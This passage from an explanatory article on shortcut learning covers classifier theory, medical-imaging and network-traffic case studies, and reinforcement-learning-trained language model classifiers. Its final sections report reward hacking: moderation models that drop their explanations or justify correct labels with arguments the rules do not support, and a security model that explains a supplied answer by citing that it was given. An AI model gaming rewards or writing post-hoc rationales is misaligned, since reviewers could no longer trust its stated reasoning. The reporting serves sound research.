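where $x_j$ is the cue in question. The fraction is the error signal. It is near 1 when the classifier is confidently wrong, near 0 when it is confidently right, and exactly 0.5 at the start, when both weights are zero.

For the core cue, $y x_c$ is always 1, so the first push is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. For the shortcut, $y x_s$ is $+3$ in 95% of cases and $-3$ in the other 5%. Its average is 2.7, so the first push is $0.5 \times 2.7 = 1.35$. With a step size of $\eta$, the core weight becomes $0.5\eta$ and the shortcut weight becomes $1.35\eta$.

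The shortcut's size then counts a second time, because the score multiplies each weight by its cue. The core cue contributes $0.5\eta$ to the score and the shortcut $3 \times 1.35\eta = 4.05\eta$, about eight times as much. In general, a shortcut of size $B$ that is right with probability $\rho$ initially contributes $B^2(2\rho - 1)$ times as much as a perfect core cue of size 1. Tripling $B$ multiplies this ratio by nine, whereas lowering $\rho$ from 100% to 95% reduces it by only a tenth.

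After this single step, the classifier is right in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, the shortcut outweighs the core cue, so worst-group accuracy is zero.

### What longer training repairs

In this example, more training solves the problem. Once the classifier is confident about the 95%, their error signals shrink and the exceptions have more influence on the weights. An exception lowers the shortcut's weight but raises the core weight, so the core weight never stops growing. With a step size of 0.1 and the exact averages above, the shortcut's contribution peaks at about 2.4 near step 50. The core cue overtakes it after roughly 230 steps, and from then on the classifier gets every case right. The shortcut's contribution settles near 1.5, but its relative influence shrinks as the core contribution keeps growing.

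When a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, long training drives the weights of a logistic regression towards the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give $y f(x) \ge 1$ on every training example. Here the weights must satisfy both $w_c + 3w_s \ge 1$ and $w_c - 3w_s \ge 1$, and the smallest that do are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) use the same arrangement of two cues to ask why maximum-margin classifiers rely on a shortcut in practice if they can ignore one so easily. In an experiment with handwritten digits and an added two-valued cue, they found that the more strongly the cue predicted the label in training, the worse a maximum-margin classifier did when they reversed the cue.

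Real inputs contain many more than two cues, and a classifier can use the others to memorise the training examples where the shortcut is wrong. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with a core cue of size 1 that is always right, a shortcut of size 10 that is right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model had 100% training accuracy and a loss of around one billionth. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

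The model had used the shortcut for the 90% of training examples where the shortcut gave the correct label, and the noise for the exceptions. Each example had 298 random numbers attached, so the model could find a combination of them that identified the training exceptions and barely changed the scores of the other examples. That combination was useless for new exceptions, and the model classified only about 30% of them correctly. More training could not help because almost no training error was left to correct.

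Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution for such data relies more on the shortcut than on the core cue, provided that the exceptions are few, there are enough noise columns and the shortcut is large enough. This happens because the maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest weights, and a weight of 0.1 on a shortcut of size 10 contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on a core cue of size 1. The result doesn't require the model to have more parameters than examples, which is the cause proposed in many earlier explanations.

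Hermann and colleagues, however, found linear models relatively unbiased, and they proved that in a simplified setting linear networks have no availability bias, while ReLU networks do. These results are compatible with the eightfold advantage above. The inputs in their synthetic experiments were built from the two cues alone, so their linear models had no noise with which to memorise exceptions. Their proof also concerns a fitted model, whereas the eightfold advantage arises on the first training step. A linear model can therefore rely on the shortcut for a time, and whether it stops doing so depends on what else is in the input and how long training lasts.

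### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Besides size, the simplicity of the rule that connects a cue to the label also makes the cue more available. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest sufficient rule, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs in order to use a cue, so one threshold is simpler than a pattern of alternating bands. The experiments combined one simple cue with several complex ones. Scrambling the simple cue reduced the trained networks to chance, but they still ranked the two classes perfectly after all the complex cues were scrambled. This held for three types of network, and increasing the number of complex cues made no difference.

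These data sets were artificial, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a separate cue in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) responded in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* by defining the bias formally and showing that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity bias describes which cue a classifier comes to rely on, and gradient starvation explains why the other cues then stop improving. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the second term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The logistic example shows the mechanism. The error on each example drives learning for every cue in it, so when a shortcut makes the classifier confident, the error signal for the core cue shrinks too. By step 50 in the calculation above, the total push on the core weight has dropped from 0.5 to about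 0.085, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of examples that are exceptions. With no exceptions in the training data, the push would fade.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, leaving a boundary very close to the data. The same thing happened with longer training, several standard methods of regularisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture.

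The paper also defines starvation precisely. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. The accompanying theorem proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that are slightly mixed together in the examples. It assumes a network so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its parameters.

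Neither tendency is always harmful. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can keep a network from fitting noise, as long as the dominant feature is still reliable when the model is in use. Classifiers trained on Waterbirds rely on the background because it is the easier cue, and the same preference would lead them to rely on the bird if that were easier to learn.

### Theory from 2026

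Most of this theory concerns linear models or networks that behave like them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network that must learn a nonlinear rule. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, and the remaining numbers are noise.

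They train a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one random batch of examples at a time. The training runs for about as long as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Their theorem states that, with high probability, accuracy at that point is

$$\text{at least } 1 - d^{-C} \text{ where the shortcut is right}, \qquad \text{at most } d^{-C} \text{ where it is wrong}$$

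for a large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, worst-group accuracy therefore tends to zero, even though the network has the capacity and roughly the amount of data it would otherwise need to learn the right rule.

The proof shows that, very early in training, each hidden unit's output weight takes the same sign as its weight on the shortcut. The shortcut then grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a similar percentage rate but starts about $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller. Later, the network becomes confident on examples where the shortcut is right. This slows the shortcut's growth but suppresses the XOR feature far more, so gradient starvation also occurs in a network that learns its own features.

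The theorem assumes small random starting weights, many hidden units, large batches and new examples at every step. Its most restrictive assumption is that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so that exceptions become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. With a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation for a single hidden unit instead of a full proof. In the simulations, the network did learn XOR if there were enough exceptions. Some units specialised in XOR while others kept the shortcut. In the idealised calculation, the XOR feature grows at the rate

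$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is about 0.28 when 5% of cases are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. Making the exceptions five times rarer would therefore roughly triple the wait.

Lim and colleagues approach the question through the neural tangent kernel. For a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$, this is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

and it measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that training can adjust independently of one another, each with an eigenvalue $\kappa_i$. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error in pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta \kappa_i t}$, so patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first.

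Lim and colleagues calculate these patterns for a linear network on data that form round clusters. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues point towards the largest clusters. If images cluster by background and nearly all waterbirds are on water, the leading patterns represent the background, which is the shortcut.

They also find that large clusters can keep their influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has magnitude

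$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k^2$ its spread. If the clusters have no spread, $\pi_k$ cancels out and rare clusters count as much as common ones. With centres at distance 1 and a spread of 1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32, and one holding 2.5% gets 0.024. Longer training can't correct this imbalance, because these weights already minimise the squared error.

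This result challenges Puli and colleagues' view that the drive towards maximum margins causes shortcut learning. They prove that a linear model with the same margin on every example would use only the core cue. Lim and colleagues show that even with a strong penalty on large outputs, which discourages large margins, a linear model favours the same cues as one trained with squared error. The disagreement seems to come from the data each assumes. Puli and colleagues' core cue is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, so equal margins are possible, but no useful linear rule can achieve them when the data form clusters that spread in every direction, as Lim and colleagues assume. Real photographs of birds vary a great deal, which suggests that changing the loss may reduce reliance on shortcuts without eliminating it.

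Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on a data set of celebrity faces. In both, the shortcut labels matched the leading patterns better than the true labels did. The researchers chose the shortcut labels after inspecting the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence.

### Large pretrained models

None of these theorems describes a large pretrained model adapted to a classification task. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers one hidden layer, one shortcut and one intended rule, and they expect it to be difficult to extend to three or more layers. The tangent-kernel results assume infinite width and, in Lim and colleagues' case, a linear network. At infinite width the kernel stays fixed, so training can reweight the network's initial features but can't develop new ones.

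Another gap is that the logistic calculation begins with zero weights and the XOR theorem with small random ones, whereas a pretrained model already has features for birds, backgrounds and much else. Pretraining could make the intended cue easier to extract, in which case the same preference for available cues would help, or it could make the shortcut easier to extract. The theorems don't predict which will happen for a particular model, and they don't apply at all to a language model that classifies from written instructions without further training.

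Experiments show that pretraining does not remove the problem. Hermann and colleagues found that background also affected bird classification in pretrained image models. D'Amour and colleagues found that how much a BERT model relied on gender depended partly on which pretraining run it came from, so some of the preference existed before the model saw any labelled examples of the task.

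## How much do shortcuts matter in working systems?

Experiments with bird images and synthetic data show that classifiers can learn shortcuts, but not how often those shortcuts cause trouble in practice. Much of the evidence on how often they do comes from medicine, where researchers can test one classifier at several hospitals with different machines and patients.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

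Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays, drawing on 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels were also more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia.

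A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on Indiana's. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. In the combined test set, a classifier could rank most such pairs by hospital alone. The rates of pneumonia imply that about 73% of the pairs set a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it. In about 25%, both images come from the same place. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of the first kind right and half of the second, by chance:

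$$0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the content of the X-rays, and measured an AUC of 0.861.

A network can use an X-ray's source as a shortcut because the image carries traces of where it was taken. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one set of images with black and white inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

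When tested within a single hospital system, the jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, no better than its 0.815 in Indiana. The figure of 0.931 had therefore overstated its ability to recognise pneumonia from the start, so the lower AUC in Indiana was not a loss of ability.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. Pneumonia affected 5% of each set, and only its division between the two sources varied:

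| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The classifier scored higher on the usual test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the label. Its performance in Indiana seems to have declined, but the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlap.

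### COVID-19 classifiers

Two years later, researchers rushing to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays recreated this problem in an extreme form. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of the classifiers were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

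DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers in the same way, using 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the NIH's collection as negatives. The classifiers did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better. When the researchers trained on the Spanish images instead, where positives and negatives came from the same region, performance again dropped sharply on the first data set.

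They also altered the images. In one experiment, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect on either image. This is strong evidence that the marker itself mattered, although it comes from a single pair of images. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before.

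Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that is also present there. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' data sets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so some of the performance that remained when testing on data from Spain may not have come from signs of disease either.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. If that is right, much of the harm from shortcuts was wasted research, because models that are never used in a clinic can't misdiagnose patients.

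### Tumour slides and linked biomarkers

Doctors often choose a cancer treatment based on the tumour's biomarkers, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene. Molecular tests take time and money, so researchers train classifiers to predict biomarkers from microscope images of stained tissue, which pathologists prepare anyway. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviews 110 such studies, published up to March 2026, and concludes that they support the idea that routine images contain hidden molecular information.

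In a study led from the University of Warwick, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found strong statistical links between biomarkers, and between biomarkers and other features of a tumour (*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, March 2026). A model trained on such data can't isolate the effect of one biomarker. For example, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a classifier meant to detect the mutation may learn to recognise MSI instead.

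A hypothetical example shows how good such a classifier can look. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and BRAF is mutated in 100 of these but in only 40 of the other 800. A classifier that reports a mutation whenever it detects MSI is right about 100 mutated tumours and 760 unmutated ones, which gives it an accuracy of 86% and an AUC of 0.80. However, it reports a mutation in every tumour with MSI and is right about only half of them, and it misses all 40 mutations in the other tumours.

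The researchers looked for this pattern by comparing several leading methods on more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, which republished the university's announcement, reports that accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI).

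A fall of this kind means that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the classifier separates two patients who both have MSI. It does not prove that the model ignores the biomarker, because a classifier that combined a faint visible sign of the BRAF mutation with a clear sign of MSI would also do worse once MSI stopped varying.

The team also compared the classifiers with tumour grade, a rating of how abnormal the cells look, which pathologists already assign. For certain tasks, the classifiers scored just over 80% and grade alone about 75%. The gap suggests that a hospital would gain much less from a classifier than a score of 80% implies, though it isn't an exact measure of what a classifier adds, because a doctor who used both might do better than with either alone. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, Fayyaz Minhas, who led the study, calls it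 a "wake-up call" rather than a condemnation of AI in pathology, and says that the tools should not yet replace molecular testing.

### Scanners, background noise and network addresses

Using machines of the same model may not prevent such problems. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four identical-model machines for photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They found differences in sensor noise, laser energy and damaged sensors. Two of the machines had scanned 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. Even after the researchers corrected the visible flaws, a classifier could identify which machine had made a scan with an AUC of 1.0. With only a patch covering about 1% of the image, the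 AUC was still 0.98. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

They then varied how strongly machine and disease were correlated in the training data, measured by the coefficient $\varphi$, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when knowing the machine is enough to know the diagnosis. At the extremes, the disease classifier relied entirely on the machine. Bias was already evident at 0.25, which corresponds to 62.5% ill on one machine and 37.5% on the other if half of all the people are ill and each machine scans half of the people. When $\varphi$ was 0, the classifier's error rates did not differ significantly between machines, even though its early layers still encoded which machine had made the scan.

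A multi-hospital study could easily reach an imbalance of $\varphi = 0.25$ if one site treats sicker patients, but the researchers created theirs deliberately. In the data as collected, $\varphi$ was only about 0.05, based on the numbers of healthy and ill people scanned on each machine. The two machines were also different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

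A similar case from materials science involves a model that estimates quantities instead of sorting inputs into categories, but the mechanism is the same. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes work by Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University, published in October 2026. They trained two neural networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Both networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one had also been pretrained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

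The two networks were similarly accurate in conventional tests. Robustness tests and maps of the regions that influenced each prediction showed that the network trained without the simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the peaks that the crystal structure produces. Pretraining on relevant material seems to have made the intended cue easier to use.

Shortcuts also occur in computer security, where companies use classifiers to identify the application or malware behind encrypted traffic. The contents are unreadable, so these classifiers rely on timing and on the packet headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranked header fields in 19 public data sets by how much each revealed about the label. Internet addresses and port numbers were consistently near the top. In a data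 set recorded on a few machines, an address may identify an application only because the researchers ran the application on the machine with that address.

Replacing the addresses and ports with zeros reduced the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained traffic classifier, on all six of the data sets where this was tested, by between 1.4 and 10.3 percentage points. The largest fall, from 39.1% to 28.7%, was in recognising ransomware families. The paper describes removing the server's name as consistently harmful too, but its results show NetMamba becoming slightly more accurate on three of the six data sets when zeros replaced the name. Each test used traffic from the same data set as the training, so the results measure how much a field contributes on that data set, not how badly the classifier would do on another network.

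Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. For each header field, they measured how much the two distributions differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.06 for packet length but 2.36 for window size, the amount of data a computer will accept at once. A classifier that learned window sizes on the fast network would receive very different values on the slow one.

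### When a correlate is useful

Some of these correlations are legitimate. Wang and colleagues argue that these features are "not inherently harmful", and that a fixed industrial network might benefit from a classifier that uses addresses. The server's name can be a valid clue to which application is running, but it is a fragile clue to malware because malware writers can change it.

In the Waterbirds example, the bird classifier was right 90% of the time, so the background classifier is more accurate on average wherever more than 90% of birds are in their usual setting. Someone who needed only a rough count of waterbirds at such a site could reasonably prefer the background classifier.

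Average accuracy is not enough to judge how much a shortcut matters when each decision affects a different person. In the invented BRAF example, the mistakes all affect patients whose BRAF status is not what their MSI status would suggest, and a separate BRAF test is most informative for these patients.

A correlate can also be stable but useless to the person making the decision. Pneumonia may always be more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and a classifier that used this difference would keep its high AUC on a mix of patients from both. But a doctor at Mount Sinai needs to distinguish among Mount Sinai's patients, whose scores are all raised by being at that hospital. The comparison with tumour grade raises a similar problem, since a classifier that mainly recognises grade adds little to what is already in the pathologist's report.

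The timing of the cue matters too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier could learn to look for the tube, and this would probably work on archived X-rays from any hospital that uses this treatment. In an emergency department, it might clear patients with a collapsed lung because they don't have a tube yet. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia project also arose from treatment. Testing on patients at the moment of decision could reveal either fault, whereas testing at more hospitals would not.

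### How common is the problem?

Published cases can't show how much shortcuts matter in working systems, partly because few of them involve systems in use. Zech and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues, and Bender and colleagues all trained their own classifiers. The commercial melanoma classifier misled by scale bars is an exception, but the experiment on it did not count errors in clinics.

Selective publication makes the published cases even harder to interpret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classifiers in use fail because of a shortcut. If researchers write up half of the failures but only 1% of the 950 sound classifiers, they will publish about 25 failures and 10 successes. The failure rate among published cases would then be around 70%, when the true rate is 5%.

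Selection can also hide failures. A developer who finds a shortcut in a commercial product has little reason to publish the finding, and a hospital that never compares the product's output with later diagnoses won't find one. Shortcuts that work equally well at every test site, as patient positioning may have done for COVID-19, are especially easy to miss. The published record could therefore overstate or understate the problem.

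A few studies provide relevant counts, but not of failures in deployed systems. Zech and colleagues found that performance was significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images, and found them in one. Medical professionals had curated the other three. This is encouraging evidence for careful curation, but the check covered only two of the many possible cues. Other fields have less evidence, and *All I Hear is Noise* describes systematic audits of clinical speech data as still limited.

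Researchers can easily find shortcuts when they look for them. A team led by Dartmouth Health trained models on knee X-rays that appeared to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the models had picked up differences between X-ray machines and their locations. Nobody would use a knee X-ray for this purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often shortcuts spoil useful classifiers. To estimate that, researchers would need to run the same checks on a random sample of classifiers in use and publish the successes along with the failures.

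## What happens when a classifier is trained by reinforcement learning?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from fixed examples and produced only a score. A language model used as a classifier often writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Developers may have the correct label for each case but no example explanations for the model to copy, so they let it write its own and reward it when the label is right. The model's outputs then become part of its training data, so training can reinforce habits of writing as well as reliance on cues in the inputs.

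*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Meta. The prompt contains an instruction, the platform's rules and the content under review. The model works through the rules and ends with "true" if the content violates them or "false" if it doesn't. The probability it gives to that final word serves as a score, and the platform flags content that scores above a threshold. On three moderation tasks, reinforcement learning with a few hundred expert labels, about as many as expert reviewers produce in a week, often matched or beat ordinary training on tens of thousands.

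### How the reward reaches the reasoning

Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. The model writes $N$ answers, each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and GRPO computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

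Suppose a correct label earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and six of eight answers to a prompt are correct. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that training on 61 examples where the original model's answers disagreed worked about as well as training on all 677.

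The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a correct label that follows careless reasoning receives the same reward as one that follows a careful reading of the rules. Any habit that tends to accompany correct labels becomes more common. Developers can slow such changes by penalizing drift from the starting model, but Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero because their classifiers did better without it.

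### Explanations that shrank

When the reward depended on the final label, the model's explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some responses gave almost no explanation before the label "true" or "false". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking.

Measured factual errors fell at the same time, but the researchers attribute this mostly to the shorter outputs. If one statement in ten is wrong, an explanation with 20 statements contains two errors on average, and one with four contains 0.4. The model's grasp of the rules had not improved, and it increasingly produced explanations that fitted the correct label but were not based on the content.

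Models that went straight into reinforcement learning increasingly ignored their instructions. Models that had first learned from example answers kept the expected structure but were more prone to factual errors, because they justified the right label with plausible arguments that the rules didn't support.

The researchers then combined four equally weighted rewards: one for the correct label, one for the required format, one for an explanation of suitable length, and one for reasoning that met a list of criteria. The last reward relied on either human annotations or a language model judge, and such judges can also be exploited. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of violations the classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For Qwen 3 8B, F1 rose from 0.49 with the label and format rewards to 0.61 with all four. The uncertainty intervals overlap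 (0.41 to 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.71), so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but a second model improved by a similar amount, from 0.47 to 0.60.

### Reward hacking, or the loss of something nobody rewarded?

If Meta needed only labels, shorter explanations would be a saving rather than reward hacking in the narrow sense. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) welcome a similar change because shorter responses save computing costs and analysts' time. Their classifier, built at the security company CrowdStrike, decides whether an alert is malicious or benign. It earned a reward of 1 only for a correct label in the right format. During reinforcement learning, its average response shrank from 426 tokens (words or pieces of words) to under 300, while its accuracy on validation data rose from 81.7% to 87.7%.

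Meta's case is less benign, since the explanations nearly disappeared and the label-only reward quickly stopped improving the labels. The higher F1 with all four rewards suggests that better reasoning also improves the labels. But the judge's criteria gave the model extra information about the rules, so the gain doesn't show that short explanations caused the lower score. Rewarding Qwen 3 8B for length without the criteria left its F1 at 0.49.

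It is probably best to say that training removed something the reward didn't encourage. This counts as reward hacking if the designers wanted explanations that reviewers could rely on. Either way, the fall in factual errors is misleading, because a developer who tracked only that number would conclude that the explanations were improving.

Khanna and colleagues also report a clearer case of specification gaming, from a stage before reinforcement learning. They ran an automated search for the best written instructions to give their model. When the search optimised only accuracy, it produced rigid rules, such as calling an alert benign if its prevalence was at least 70, and reached about 87.5% on validation data. The researchers rejected these rules as brittle and unhelpful to analysts. They added a language-model judge that scored instructions on qualities such as how many fields of the alert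 they used, and accuracy at this stage fell to 72.0%. The system returned to the accuracy of the rejected rules only after two further stages of training.

In the first of those stages, the model learned from explanations it had written. When it got a case wrong, the researchers showed it the correct answer and asked it to explain why that answer was right. It often replied with something like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". The researchers then rewrote the prompt and kept only explanations that a judge rated as genuine independent analysis. These changes remove the obvious failures, but an explanation can read like independent analysis even if the model started from the answer.

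### Overconfidence

A moderation or security team needs a usable probability as well as a label, because it has to decide which cases to handle automatically. Written reasoning interferes with this. By the time the model reaches the label, its reasoning has usually stated the conclusion, so the next word is almost certain. If $q$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the label, the model's final word has the probability $P(y \mid r, q)$, whereas the team needs the average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

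$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_r P(y \mid r, q)\, P(r \mid q)$$

Suppose a classifier judges the same post ten times. Seven attempts conclude that the post breaks the rules and three conclude that it doesn't, each with a 99% probability on the final word. Each attempt looks almost certain, but the average probability of a violation is about 0.7. Liu and colleagues estimated this average by sampling several attempts. With four attempts per case, the share of violations they could catch at 90% precision rose by five percentage points on one task, and more attempts brought no clear benefit.

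Khanna and colleagues instead trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and to estimate whether the label was right. When they used an untrained model, its estimates clustered so tightly that the system could not close any alerts automatically at the required precision. With the trained model, the system could close 64.8% of benign alerts in the test data, compared with 21.8% for a classifier trained to give labels without reasoning. The team had set the threshold so that 98% of closed alerts would be benign, but only 90.8% were benign in the test data, which was collected after the validation data. The classifier without reasoning lost only 0.6 percentage points of precision, so the reasoning system closed more alerts but was also more sensitive to distribution shift.

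GRPO can also cause overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict uncertain yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was $\log \hat p$ if the event happened and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it didn't, where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability. This reward is highest on average when $\hat p$ equals the true probability.

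The problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's predictions cluster tightly around 0.7. A prediction that is higher by a small amount $\delta$ gains about $\delta/0.7$ when the event happens and loses about $\delta/0.3$ when it doesn't. The average change is zero, as it should be:

$$0.7 \cdot \frac{\delta}{0.7} - 0.3 \cdot \frac{\delta}{0.3} = 0$$

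GRPO compares answers to one prompt with one recorded outcome. When the event happens, the rewards in the group have a standard deviation of about $s/0.7$, where $s$ is the spread of the predictions. When it doesn't, the figure is about $s/0.3$. Dividing by these makes the gain and the loss equal in size, and the average becomes

$$0.7 \cdot \frac{\delta}{s} - 0.3 \cdot \frac{\delta}{s} = 0.4\,\frac{\delta}{s}$$

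which favours the higher prediction. The same calculation applies wherever the predictions cluster, so any event with a probability above one half drives them towards 1, and any event below one half drives them towards 0. In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, the predictions did end up at the highest or lowest value available.

They found the same problem when a language model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.29 with standard GRPO, but at most 0.04 without the division or with either of two other algorithms. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* (2026) points out that with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between categories. These distortions come from how the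 algorithm uses the reward. They are not reward hacking, because the distorted predictions earn less reward on average than honest ones.

### Being wrong on purpose

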